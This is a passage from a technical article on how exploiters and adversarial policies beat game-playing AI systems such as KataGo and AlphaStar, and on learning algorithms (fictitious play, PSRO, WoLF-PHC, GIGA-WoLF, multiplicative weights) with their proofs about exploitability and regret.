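At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but KataGo still lost most games with about 2,400 times as much. The last two win rates could be off by about ten points, because each comes from only 50 games.

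The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, which forms a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. Some researchers had expected such cycles to fade in games like Go as players get stronger. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player this weak should win no games, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

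The strategy itself transferred much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. According to *Human games*, Pelrine beat the strongest bot then available on the Go server KGS in 14 of 15 games. Pelrine also captured the ring in the other game, but the bot had enough points left to win. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would make a top human player practically certain to beat anyone.

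### Why self-play had missed the weakness

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to attack, since self-play tends to find easy exploits and train them away. But self-play can remove an exploit only if one of the two copies tries it. KataGo's network rated its rings as safe, so neither copy had a reason to attack one, and neither lost games by building one. As in the entry game, the players avoided the moves that would have corrected their wrong estimate. Large rings that are in any danger are also rare in normal play, and David Wu, KataGo's developer, has estimated that they occur in fewer than one game in a thousand.

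Wu also blamed the type of network, but stressed that this explanation was not proven. Whether a group of stones survives depends partly on its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo's convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points, a step at a time. Wu suspects that it learned to add up liberties by passing counts along the stones, which works for a branching group but counts some liberties repeatedly in a ring. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, an online discussion opened by RobertJasiek, Wu described editing many positions by hand and finding that the big misjudgement appeared only when an added connection closed the ring. Wu had also found the same misjudgement in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo in about 2020 or 2021, so the weakness was known before anyone had a reliable way to exploit it.

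Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution causes the weakness by training a Go program on a vision transformer, a network in which every point on the board can exchange information directly with every other. They estimated that the program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. Even with 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games to a version of the cyclic adversary trained against it. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause, and Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining candidate. They suggested that a program gets little incentive to explore when its only opponent chooses moves exactly as it does.

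*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a purely convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attack, the "attack probability" was 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for the mixed one, so the architecture matters, even if it isn't decisive. Ju and colleagues trained both networks on a million games between strong human players, not by self-play. The convolutional network was still vulnerable, which suggests that the shortage of threatened rings in the data matters more than where the data came from. Self-play is then one of several ways to end up with such a gap. Its particular weakness is that it can't fill the gap by itself if both copies misjudge the same positions.

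### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This forces self-play into positions it would otherwise rarely reach, much like making player 1 enter occasionally. It worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. Wu noted early on that the improvement was greatest in positions close to the capture and would take several generations of networks to spread back to earlier moves.

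Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the defended networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues continued with later networks and tried two defences of their own, the transformer and nine rounds of iterated training. In the iterated training, they alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and trained KataGo to beat that adversary. KataGo played 18% of its games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself. The table lists how often newly trained adversaries won. The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

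| Defended program | Type of attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
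| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups becomes alive again.

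The defences did make attacks harder. The unpatched KataGo of 2022 lost 72% of its games even with ten million visits, while the program with nine rounds of training hardly ever lost to the separately trained adversary when using 4,096 visits. But at 512 visits that adversary won four games out of five, and training it took less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program it attacked. After each round KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, at least with some search, but it didn't learn a general defence. To a human player, the rings in these attacks differ only in details and are all about equally easy to defend against.

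More recent evidence is limited. KataGo's public run switched its self-play to transformer networks in August and September 2026, and its developers describe the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. There seems to be no published attack on them yet. Tseng's experiment gives no reason to expect a transformer to be immune, though KataGo's networks, unlike Tseng's, have also trained on games that start with a ring on the board. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), quotes the champion Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, as saying that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing like fools. He said this on a livestream, without a match to support it.

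### Exploiters inside the training loop

KataGo's developers had to know about the rings before they could add them to the training data. Training against exploiters makes the search for such gaps part of the algorithm. Ding and colleagues tested a Nash DQN variant that does this with a single exploiter. The best-known large system is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes its league, which trained twelve agents at once, all starting from networks that had learned to imitate human games, and kept frozen copies of the agents as opponents.

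Three of the twelve were main agents, the agents meant for use, one for each of the game's three races. A main agent played 35% of its games in ordinary self-play and 50% against frozen players from the whole league. The remaining 15% were against earlier main agents it could no longer beat and old exploiters. The league matched it more often with opponents it was less likely to beat. If an opponent's weight is (1 − p)², where p is the main agent's chance of beating it, then three opponents it beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time get weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. The hardest gets about 76% of the games and the easiest about 1%.

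Another three agents, the main exploiters, played only against the main agents and their earlier versions. Like the Go adversary, a main exploiter didn't have to be good against anyone else, and it practised on older versions when it won too rarely against the current ones. Once it beat the main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league froze a copy of it. The league then reset the exploiter to the network that imitated humans, so that it could look for another weakness. The copy stayed in the pool, which kept the main agents from forgetting how to defend against it. The last six agents, the league exploiters, looked for strategies that beat the whole pool, in case all the main agents shared a weakness.

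After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the game's official ladder. In the team's comparisons, training in a league with exploiters produced stronger agents than training main agents alone. But the ladder rank doesn't measure how AlphaStar would do against opponents trained to beat it, because it played under anonymous accounts and its human opponents had no chance to train against it. KataGo would also have done well on this kind of test, although trained adversaries can beat it.

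The mix of opponents in a league affects what its agents can handle. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares several ways of training agents for a card game with hidden information. In its A-plus recipe, agents played 58% to 60% of their late training games against fixed opponents instead of snapshots of themselves, about twice the share in one rival recipe and many times that in another. These agents did best against four outsiders (a random player, a hand-written bot and two language models) but finished near the bottom of a playoff among the trained agents. They also did better against every outsider than agents from an otherwise identical recipe, although nobody had measured how often that recipe used fixed opponents. None of the outsiders had trained to beat these agents, so the result concerns unfamiliar play in general, not exploiters.

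### Policy-space response oracles

The league's proportions and thresholds are rules of thumb, and no theorem covers them. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), chooses the opponents by solving a small game. A run goes as follows:

1. Give each player one starting strategy.
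2. Play every strategy of player 1 against every strategy of player 2, and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Solve the table as a one-shot game. The result is an equilibrium mixture of each player's strategies so far.
4. For each player, train a best response to the opponent's mixture, which stays frozen during the training.
5. If neither best response gains anything, stop. Otherwise add the new strategies to the table and return to step 2.

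With exact best responses and payoffs, this is the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003. It must end at a Nash equilibrium, because a finite game has finitely many deterministic strategies and every round before the last adds at least one that is new. Step 3 can also use other mixtures. Responding only to the opponent's latest strategy gives the simplest form of self-play, and responding to an even mixture of all the opponent's past strategies gives fictitious play.

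In the entry game, suppose that PSRO starts where self-play got stuck, with player 1 staying out and player 2 picking L 30% of the time. In the first round, player 1's best response is to enter, which gains 0.4. A reinforcement learner that starts afresh will find this quickly, since it has no old estimate of −0.6 to keep it out. Player 2 has nothing to gain against an opponent who stays out. In the second round player 1's equilibrium strategy in the table is to enter, so player 2's best response is always to pick L. Player 1's payoffs in the table are now:

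| | L 30% of the time | Always L |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Enter | 0.4 | −1 |

Player 1's equilibrium strategy is to stay out again, but player 2 must now keep player 1 from gaining by entering. If player 2 uses "always L" with probability q, entering earns 0.4(1 − q) − q, which is zero or less when q is at least 2/7. At q = 2/7, player 2 picks L half the time overall. Neither player can gain any more, so the run stops. Player 1 behaves as it did at the start, but player 2's strategy can no longer be exploited.

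A run that stops early can end with a strategy as exploitable as the one it started with. In rock-paper-scissors, a run that starts with rock adds paper, and the equilibrium of the table is then to play paper every time, which is as exploitable as rock was. Exploitability stays at 1 until the run adds scissors, when it drops straight to 0.

### The cost of finding every hole

Each round of PSRO needs a new best response for each player, and in a large game each one takes a full reinforcement-learning run. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence, the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defences. PSRO also has to estimate a payoff table, which has k² entries when each player has k strategies. These demands may help to explain why PSRO did poorly in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison, where each method had 10 million steps in total to divide among its rounds.

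Double oracle can also need a very large number of rounds. Suppose two players each secretly choose a whole number from 1 to n. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one, and equal numbers draw. The best strategy is to choose n, which never loses. But if double oracle starts with both players on 1, the best response is 2, because it wins 2 points where any higher number would win only 1. The table's equilibrium is then for both to play 2, the best response to that is 3, and the algorithm goes through every number up to n this way. If the players choose their numbers through 20 yes-or-no decisions, n is 1,048,576, and double oracle needs over a million best responses to learn to answer yes every time.

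Zhang and Sandholm proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) that the number of rounds double oracle needs can grow exponentially with the size of a sequential game. For games written out as a full tree of moves, their proof assumes that the algorithm picks the least helpful option when several best responses or equilibria are equally good. For games described more compactly, by hidden states and rules for moving between them, the bound holds however the algorithm breaks ties. Many games need far fewer rounds than these worst cases, but someone running PSRO on a large game can't count on reaching the last round.

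Exploiters that need less training would help with both leagues and PSRO. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) describes one designed for video-game studios, which don't have weeks for league training each time a game changes. An exploiter in a league trains against an agent whose network is available. An ordinary exploiter uses that network only to generate the opponent's moves, and may get no feedback on its own moves until the game ends. The Minimax Exploiter also uses the agent's estimates of how well the agent is doing, and earns extra reward for moves that lead to positions where those estimates are low, so it gets feedback on every move. In simple turn-based games, Atari games and the commercial fighting game For Honor, it learned from less data than standard exploiters did.

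However, its shortcut relies on the agent's own value estimates, which are least reliable in situations that self-play rarely reaches. During a cyclic attack, KataGo's network gives KataGo a near-certain chance of winning until just before the capture. A reward based on that estimate would discourage an exploiter from building up the attack, and the reward for actually winning would have to outweigh this effect. The method probably works better for weaknesses that the value estimates already reflect than for ones they miss completely. Bairamian and colleagues didn't test it on Go.

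MADRID, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches directly for situations in which a fixed agent does badly, without training an exploiter. It keeps a varied collection of these situations instead of only the worst. This is much faster than training an adversary, and it works with any kind of agent. But the search doesn't find a way to reach the situations, and a weakness adds to exploitability only if an opponent can steer the game to it. An exploiter that reaches the weakness while playing whole games proves that this is possible.

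Whatever the method, once an exploiter finds a weakness that lets it win, its training gives it no incentive to find others. In Go, the cyclic attack turned up only after Wang and colleagues had blocked the passing trick. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack because they started one adversary from an early version that hadn't yet learned to use rings. The adversaries they trained from later versions found more ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggested that PSRO, or the regularized method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, might find such strategies automatically and train the program to withstand them, but they didn't try either on Go. Their own final program beat all nine of the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary still found a ring attack that the program couldn't handle.

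## Opponents that adapt while the learner is still learning

A program that keeps learning during play may be able to repair a weakness after an exploiter finds it, which a frozen program can't do. But an exploiter who knows the learning rule can choose moves to influence what the learner does next. In matching pennies, for example, fictitious play can lose badly to such an exploiter.

### Losing every round with a perfect average

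A fictitious player who wins when the coins match, and plays Heads when the opponent's record is even, loses every round to the alternating opponent described earlier:

| Round | Opponent's record before the round (Heads–Tails) | Learner plays | Opponent plays | Learner's total | Learner's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0 | Heads | Tails | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0–1 | Tails | Heads | −2 | 2 |
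| 3 | 1–1 | Heads | Tails | −3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1–2 | Tails | Heads | −4 | 4 |

The pattern repeats forever, so after any even number of rounds T the learner's regret is T.

Yet the learner has played Heads in exactly half the rounds, so its average strategy after round 10,000 is an even mixture. No opponent can exploit that mixture, even though the learner lost all 10,000 rounds. The average strategy shows how often the learner played Heads but not when, and the opponent won entirely by exploiting the timing.

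In self-play, fictitious play's average regret goes to zero because the learner rarely switches actions. Its regret can't exceed what it would have gained by making each switch one round earlier, which in matching pennies is at most 2 points per switch. In the self-play run described earlier, the matcher's runs of Heads and Tails get longer and longer, so it switches only 70 times in 10,000 rounds. Its regret is therefore at most 140, or 0.014 per round. Fudenberg and Levine identified this condition in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play* (1995), where they state that fictitious play does nearly as well as the best response to the opponent's past frequencies if it switches infrequently. But an exploiter controls how often the learner switches. The alternating opponent makes it switch after every round, so the limit on regret becomes too large to be useful.

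### Why the learner has to randomize

Fudenberg and Levine (1995) point out in *Conditional Universal Consistency* that an opponent can defeat any deterministic rule, not just fictitious play, by predicting the learner's next action and choosing the reply that hurts it most. Against such an opponent, a deterministic learner can't average more than the best payoff that a single action guarantees. That payoff is −1 in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where an even mixture guarantees 0. In games such as chess, where optimal play needs no randomizing, being predictable does not by itself hurt a player.

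Fudenberg and Levine want a learning rule to have the no-regret property, which they call universal consistency. David Blackwell in 1956 and James Hannan in 1957 designed the first rules that have it. Every such rule must randomize in some situations.

A small change to fictitious play is enough to come arbitrarily close. Instead of always taking the best response, the player picks action a with probability proportional to

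e^(κu(a))

where u(a) is the average payoff that a would have earned against the opponent's record, and κ sets how strongly the player favours better actions. As κ grows, the rule approaches ordinary fictitious play. The formula is that of multiplicative weights, except that it uses average payoffs instead of totals.

With κ = 10, the alternating opponent wins fewer than 40 points in 10,000 rounds. When the record is even, the learner mixes evenly and loses nothing on average. When one action leads by a single round out of t, the learner favours it by only about κ/t, which soon becomes tiny. The smoothing also prevents the learner from fully exploiting a weak opponent. Against someone who plays Heads 60% of the time, always playing Heads earns 0.2 per round, while the smoothed rule earns about 0.193. A larger κ narrows this gap but makes the learner lose more to the alternating opponent.

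*Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent* (Li and Tewari, 2017) studies another repair. Before each move, the learner flips a coin for every past round and best-responds only to the rounds that came up heads. Li and Tewari proved that the average regret of this rule goes to zero against any opponent, provided the learner flips new coins before every move. If it flips one coin per past round and keeps the result, the rule does just as well against opponents who ignore its moves, but an opponent who reacts to them can make its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Such an opponent can infer the old flips from the learner's moves, and the rule is then as predictable as ordinary fictitious play.

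Universal consistency is still a modest standard, since it only requires the learner to break even against the opponent who beats fictitious play, even though that opponent simply alternates between Tails and Heads. Fudenberg and Levine therefore suggest sorting past rounds into categories, for example by the opponent's previous move, and running smoothed fictitious play separately in each. Because this opponent's previous move determines its next one, the learner would soon win almost every round. With more categories, the learner can exploit more patterns, but the guarantee holds only if the number of categories grows more slowly than the number of rounds. With a separate category for every round, the learner would have to guess each move correctly, which no rule can guarantee.

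### Two criteria and the opponents they leave out

In 2002 Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed two criteria for a learning algorithm in multiagent reinforcement learning. If the other players settle on fixed strategies, the learner should settle on a best response to them. The learner should also converge to a fixed strategy itself. No algorithm can meet both criteria against every opponent, so in practice they required convergence only in self-play.

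Bowling and Veloso's algorithm, WoLF-PHC, is a form of policy hill-climbing (PHC). A PHC learner keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff. After every round, it raises the probability of the action with the highest estimate by a small step and lowers the others. WoLF stands for "win or learn fast" because the learner takes larger steps when losing and smaller ones when winning. This damps the cycles that self-play produces in games such as matching pennies. Bowling and Veloso proved that an idealized version, with infinitely small steps and full knowledge of the opponent's current probabilities, converges to equilibrium in two-player games with two actions each. The practical version seemed to do the same in experiments.

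Conitzer and Sandholm, in *AWESOME*, extended both guarantees to every finite repeated game in 2003. The name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". The algorithm computes an equilibrium in advance and divides play into blocks of rounds, or epochs:

1. It plays its equilibrium strategy and, at the end of each epoch, compares every player's action frequencies with the equilibrium.
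2. If the frequencies are too far off, it picks one action at random and plays it throughout the next epoch.
3. At the end of each later epoch, it switches to another action if that action would have done significantly better against the frequencies it has just seen.
4. If any player's frequencies change too much from one epoch to the next, it forgets everything and returns to step 1.

AWESOME uses longer epochs and stricter tests over time, so that chance fluctuations eventually stop causing restarts. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it converges to a best response against opponents whose strategies eventually stop changing, and to a Nash equilibrium in self-play.

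The two criteria cover only opponents that settle on a fixed strategy or run the same algorithm as the learner, and an exploiter does neither. Conitzer and Sandholm call the two properties minimal and concede in a footnote that an algorithm with both might still be unsatisfactory. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (2005), say that WoLF-PHC and AWESOME come with no payoff guarantee against opponents that keep changing, and that such opponents could exploit either algorithm without limit. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* repeats the criticism.

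The loss can be large. Suppose AWESOME plays matching pennies as the matcher, with tests strict enough to detect the changes in play below. In the first epoch, AWESOME mixes evenly while the exploiter plays only Heads, and they break even on average. AWESOME then rejects the equilibrium and plays a single random action for a whole epoch. The exploiter sees that action in the first round and wins every remaining round by playing the opposite. At the end of the epoch, AWESOME switches to the action that would have beaten the exploiter, but the exploiter switches too and wins every round of the next epoch. AWESOME then detects that the action frequencies have changed and restarts, and the cycle repeats. The exploiter breaks even in one epoch out of three and wins nearly every round of the other two. Since epochs lengthen after each restart, the exploiter wins about two thirds of a point per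 round or more for as long as play continues.

Both of AWESOME's theorems remain true throughout. The opponent never becomes stationary and isn't a copy of AWESOME, so neither theorem applies.

### Decoy and switch

*Playing is believing* (Chang and Kaelbling, 2001) introduces PHC-Exploiter, an algorithm that exploits PHC learners without needing to know their strategy. A PHC learner changes its probabilities a little at a time, but its opponent can change its strategy from one round to the next. PHC-Exploiter uses a decoy strategy to draw the learner towards one action, then immediately switches to the strategy that beats that action. It is already preparing the next switch by the time the learner has adjusted.

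In matching pennies, let the exploiter win when the coins differ, and let x and y be the exploiter's and the learner's probabilities of Heads. The exploiter's average payoff per round is then

(1 − 2x)(2y − 1)

The learner wants to match, so y falls whenever x is below one half and rises whenever x is above it. Take as the unit of time the number of rounds the learner needs to move from all Tails to all Heads. The cycle has four phases of half a unit each:

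| Phase | Exploiter's chance of Heads (x) | Learner's chance of Heads (y) | Exploiter's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0 | Falls from 1 to 1/2 | +1/4 |
| Decoy | Rises from 0 to 1/2 | Falls from 1/2 to 0 | −1/12 |
| Win | 1 | Rises from 0 to 1/2 | +1/4 |
| Decoy | Falls from 1 to 1/2 | Rises from 1/2 to 1 | −1/12 |

In the opening phase, the exploiter always plays Tails against a learner who mostly plays Heads. If y is the learner's probability of Heads, the exploiter wins the integral of 2y − 1 from y = 1/2 to y = 1, which is 1/4. Once the learner passes 50/50, Tails starts to lose. The exploiter gradually moves towards 50/50 itself, but keeps Tails the more likely action so that the learner continues towards all Tails. At time t in this phase, the exploiter's probability of Heads is x = t and the learner's is y = 1/2 − t, so the exploiter's payoff is −2t(1 − 2t), and its integral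 from 0 to 1/2 is −1/12. The learner is now certain to play Tails, and the exploiter switches to all Heads.

The gradual change matters because playing only Tails all the way down would have lost the exploiter 1/4 in the decoy phase, which is everything it had won. With the gradual change, a full cycle earns 1/4 − 1/12 + 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/3. The cycle takes two units of time, so the exploiter averages 1/6 per round. If the learner changes its probability by 0.0001 per round, a cycle lasts 20,000 rounds and wins the exploiter about 3,300 points.

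Chang and Kaelbling treat 1/6 as the upper bound on what their algorithm can win per round, though a different exploiter might do better. In the idealized model, the learner adjusts at full speed however slightly the exploiter favors one action, so an exploiter that stayed just off 50/50 during the decoy phases would lose almost nothing in them, and its average winnings would approach 1/4 per round. A real learner estimates payoffs from noisy results, so the exploiter would have to favor one action more clearly to keep the learner adjusting.

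In the experiment, PHC-Exploiter played WoLF-PHC, whose step size varies, and had to estimate both the learner's strategy and how fast it was changing. It counted the learner's actions over the last 5,000 rounds and compared the result with an estimate from 5,000 rounds earlier. These estimates lagged behind the learner's actual play, and the exploiter won an average of 0.08 per round, about half the bound. This came to about 8,000 points over 100,000 rounds, despite WoLF-PHC's guarantee of convergence in self-play.

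### Regret as a further requirement

Chang and Kaelbling also tried their exploiter against a multiplicative-weights learner, but it earned only its equilibrium payoff. Bowling responded to their attack in *Convergence and No-Regret in Multiagent Learning* (2004) by adding zero average regret to the requirements for a learning algorithm. In a two-player zero-sum game, some fixed strategy always earns at least the game value, so a learner with low average regret can't average much less than that.

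Bowling's algorithm, GIGA-WoLF, keeps two strategies. Here x is the strategy it plays, and z is a slower reference. GIGA, which Martin Zinkevich had introduced, is plain gradient ascent: it shifts probability towards the actions that would have earned more in the last round, with steps that shrink over time. After each round, GIGA-WoLF does the following:

1. It updates x by a GIGA step.
2. It updates z by a GIGA step one third as large.
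3. It moves x towards z, by no more than the distance z has just moved.

The last step speeds x up when its payoff is lower than z's and slows it down when its payoff is higher. This applies the WoLF principle without needing to know the equilibrium. The regret proof also compares x with z. Because z is an ordinary GIGA learner, Zinkevich's earlier result bounds its regret. Bowling showed that x's total payoff can't be much lower than z's, and adding the two bounds gives a bound on x's regret. With two actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the total regret after T rounds is at most 6√T − 2.

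For 100,000 rounds this limit is about 1,900 points, or 0.019 per round. No opponent, however well informed, can win more than that on average in matching pennies, whereas PHC-Exploiter won about 8,000 points from WoLF-PHC over the same number of rounds. The limit assumes that the learner sees what every action would have earned. Bowling's experiments used estimates from the chosen actions only, and the paper does not prove the limit for that case.

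Bowling's convergence proof is narrower, covering only two-player, two-action games in which GIGA-WoLF plays against GIGA rather than itself. In experiments, GIGA-WoLF also converged to equilibrium in self-play in nearly all the games tested, while GIGA kept cycling. A guarantee about average payoffs doesn't rule out early losses. Both algorithms have no regret, so their average payoffs must go to zero when they play each other at rock-paper-scissors. But in one such match GIGA-WoLF won a good deal from GIGA early on, and the average took a long time to shrink.

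*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) examines how much an exploiter can win from a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game before the learner's averages converge. It covers follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms, a family that includes multiplicative weights. Each of these learners picks the strategy that maximizes its total payoff so far minus a penalty that keeps it from jumping to a single action. An exploiter who knows the game and the learner's rule can win at most the game value per round plus the learner's regret, and the paper shows that it can win an amount of that order.

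A learner with a small step size η is slow to drop bad actions. Meanwhile, an opponent who only repeats an equilibrium strategy collects a surplus proportional to 1/η and to the number of bad actions. If η is large, the learner reacts strongly to each round, and an opponent who alternates between strategies can exploit those reactions for a surplus proportional to ηT over T rounds. Rock-paper-scissors has no bad actions against the even mixture, so an equilibrium player wins nothing extra there, but an alternating one still does. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that alternation works with high probability in randomly generated games. The learner does best with η of order 1/√T, which balances the two losses and makes the total loss of order √T.

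Suppose a learner plays matching pennies using multiplicative weights with step size η, against an opponent who alternates Tails and Heads. The learner mixes evenly in one round and, for small η, leans the wrong way by about η in the next, so it loses about η points every two rounds. With η = 0.01, it loses about 50 points in 10,000 rounds, and the standard regret bound limits any opponent's winnings over that time to about 119 points on average. With η fixed at 1, the same opponent would win about 0.38 points per round forever. Multiplicative weights is therefore a no-regret algorithm only if its step size shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

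*The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) treats the same contest as an optimal control problem. Hedge is another name for multiplicative weights. The state is the learner's accumulated payoffs, and the exploiter chooses each move for both its immediate payoff and its effect on the next state.

### A floor under the payoff

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), objected that Bowling and Veloso's criteria concern the agent's play rather than its reward, and hold only in the limit. They proposed three requirements on the average payoff:

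- **Targeted optimality.** Against a chosen class of opponents, the algorithm earns nearly as much as a best response.
- **Compatibility.** In self-play, it earns nearly as much as in a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone.
- **Safety.** Against any opponent, it earns nearly the security value, the most that a player can guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is the game value.

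The algorithm must meet all three requirements with high probability within a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game and the desired precision. Compatibility adds little in zero-sum games, where every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff. Safety is the requirement that protects against exploiters.

The MetaStrategy algorithm begins by testing the opponent. If the opponent looks stationary, it plays a best response. Otherwise, it sticks with a fixed "bully" strategy, designed to do well once the opponent adapts to it, as long as that strategy is working. If neither applies, it best-responds to recent play, much like fictitious play. Whenever its average payoff drops too far below the security value, it switches to a strategy that guarantees that value until the average recovers.

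The check works even though the rest of the algorithm is easy to predict. Suppose the tolerance in matching pennies is 0.01 per round. PHC-Exploiter could push the learner's average down to about −0.01, and then the learner would fall back to mixing evenly and stop losing. As its average rose towards zero, it would resume learning and the exploiter could repeat this, but the long-run loss would stay near 0.01 per round. The fallback needs an equilibrium strategy, which is easy to find in matching pennies. In poker the fallback would be approximate, so an opponent could also exploit its errors.

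A guaranteed minimum payoff is weaker than zero regret in one respect. Against an opponent who always plays Heads, a safe learner may only break even, while a no-regret learner must eventually win nearly every round. Powers and Shoham rely on targeted optimality to cover such opponents. In 2004 they proved targeted optimality only against stationary opponents. A year later they extended the proof to opponents whose moves depend on the last k rounds, using a new algorithm called Manipulator. Its training time grows exponentially with k, and it did less well in adversarial games such as matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where players can't gain by cooperating.

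More recent work trains the learning rule itself. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network that reads an agent's own match history and outputs changes to its strategy. After training, the network stays fixed while the strategy it controls continues to change. In the paper's tournament of seven methods in repeated matching pennies, a naive learner finished last. It follows the gradient of its own payoff as if the opponent would never change.

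Lee and colleagues also borrowed the idea behind policy-space response oracles. In each of six rounds, they trained an exploiter against the current learning rule, added it to the training opponents and continued training the rule. The exploiters could see the agent's current strategy and choose their own after it had updated. The six rounds lowered the rule's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144, in a game with payoffs between −1 and 1. The trained rule beat every other entrant in the tournament, but exploiters built to beat it still won. GIGA-WoLF has a proven limit on its losses to any opponent, but the only evidence of how much a learned rule can lose comes from testing it against particular exploiters.

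### Three tests side by side

The table compares fictitious play and multiplicative weights in matching pennies. T is the number of rounds.

| Test | Fictitious play | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Still learning, against an opponent who knows the rule | Can lose every round, so regret grows in proportion to T | With a step size of order 1/√T, loses a total of order √T at most |
| Current strategy frozen after self-play | Always a single action, with exploitability 1 | With a fixed step size, drifts away from 50/50 until exploitability is close to one half or higher |
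| Average strategy frozen after self-play | Exploitability goes to zero | With a step size of order 1/√T, exploitability goes to zero |

The two algorithms differ mainly in the top row. Taken alone, their average strategies after self-play give no reason to prefer either algorithm, and their current strategies give reason to reject both.

The result in the bottom row depends on training in self-play. Robinson's theorem, as *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* states it, assumes that both players use fictitious play. If the opponent plays Heads for a thousand rounds, a fictitious player's average strategy is Heads every time, and an exploiter wins every round against it. The alternating opponent happened to leave the learner with an even mixture because it had to keep its own record balanced to keep winning.

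### An NFSP agent that keeps learning

No published experiment seems to have let a neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) agent keep learning while an exploiter played against it, so the following is inferred from how the agent works. The agent would still play its latest best response in 10% of games and its average strategy in the rest. Once random exploration has died away, the best response is deterministic in every situation.

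Suppose such an agent plays matching pennies and its average strategy has reached an even mixture. If its current best response is Heads, it plays Heads in 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 55% of games. An exploiter who always plays the opposite of the current best response wins 0.1 per game. The exploiter can detect the 55/45 lean from a few hundred games, without seeing inside the network or knowing which games use the best response, provided the best response doesn't change too quickly. This is the weakness of fictitious play, reduced to a tenth because the agent uses its best response in only a tenth of games. Raising that share would make the agent easier to exploit while it learns.

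The average strategy would be much harder to steer. Suppose 20 million best-response moves from self-play have already passed through the reservoir, and the agent then plays a million games of matching pennies against the exploiter. About 100,000 of these games use the best response, so the new moves make up about 0.5% of the total. The exploiter could therefore shift the average strategy only slightly, but the agent would also be slow to correct a flaw that the exploiter had found in it. Correction could be faster in situations that self-play had hardly visited, because almost all the moves stored for them would be new, although those moves would still be a small share of the network's training data.

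The best-response network adapts faster because its memory holds only recent games, but it still learns from stored games. Zhang and colleagues argue that NFSP therefore struggles in games such as real-time strategy, where an agent must follow its opponents' changing strategies as it plays. An exploiter that deliberately changes its strategy faster than new games replace the stored ones would cause the same problem.

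If the agent stopped learning and played only its average strategy, it would no longer lose by playing a predictable best response. But its strategy would again be fixed, so an exploiter could profit from any remaining flaw indefinitely.

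## Games with more than two players

Three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. The payoffs sum to zero, as in matching pennies, but with three players even an exact equilibrium strategy does not protect a player from exploiters.

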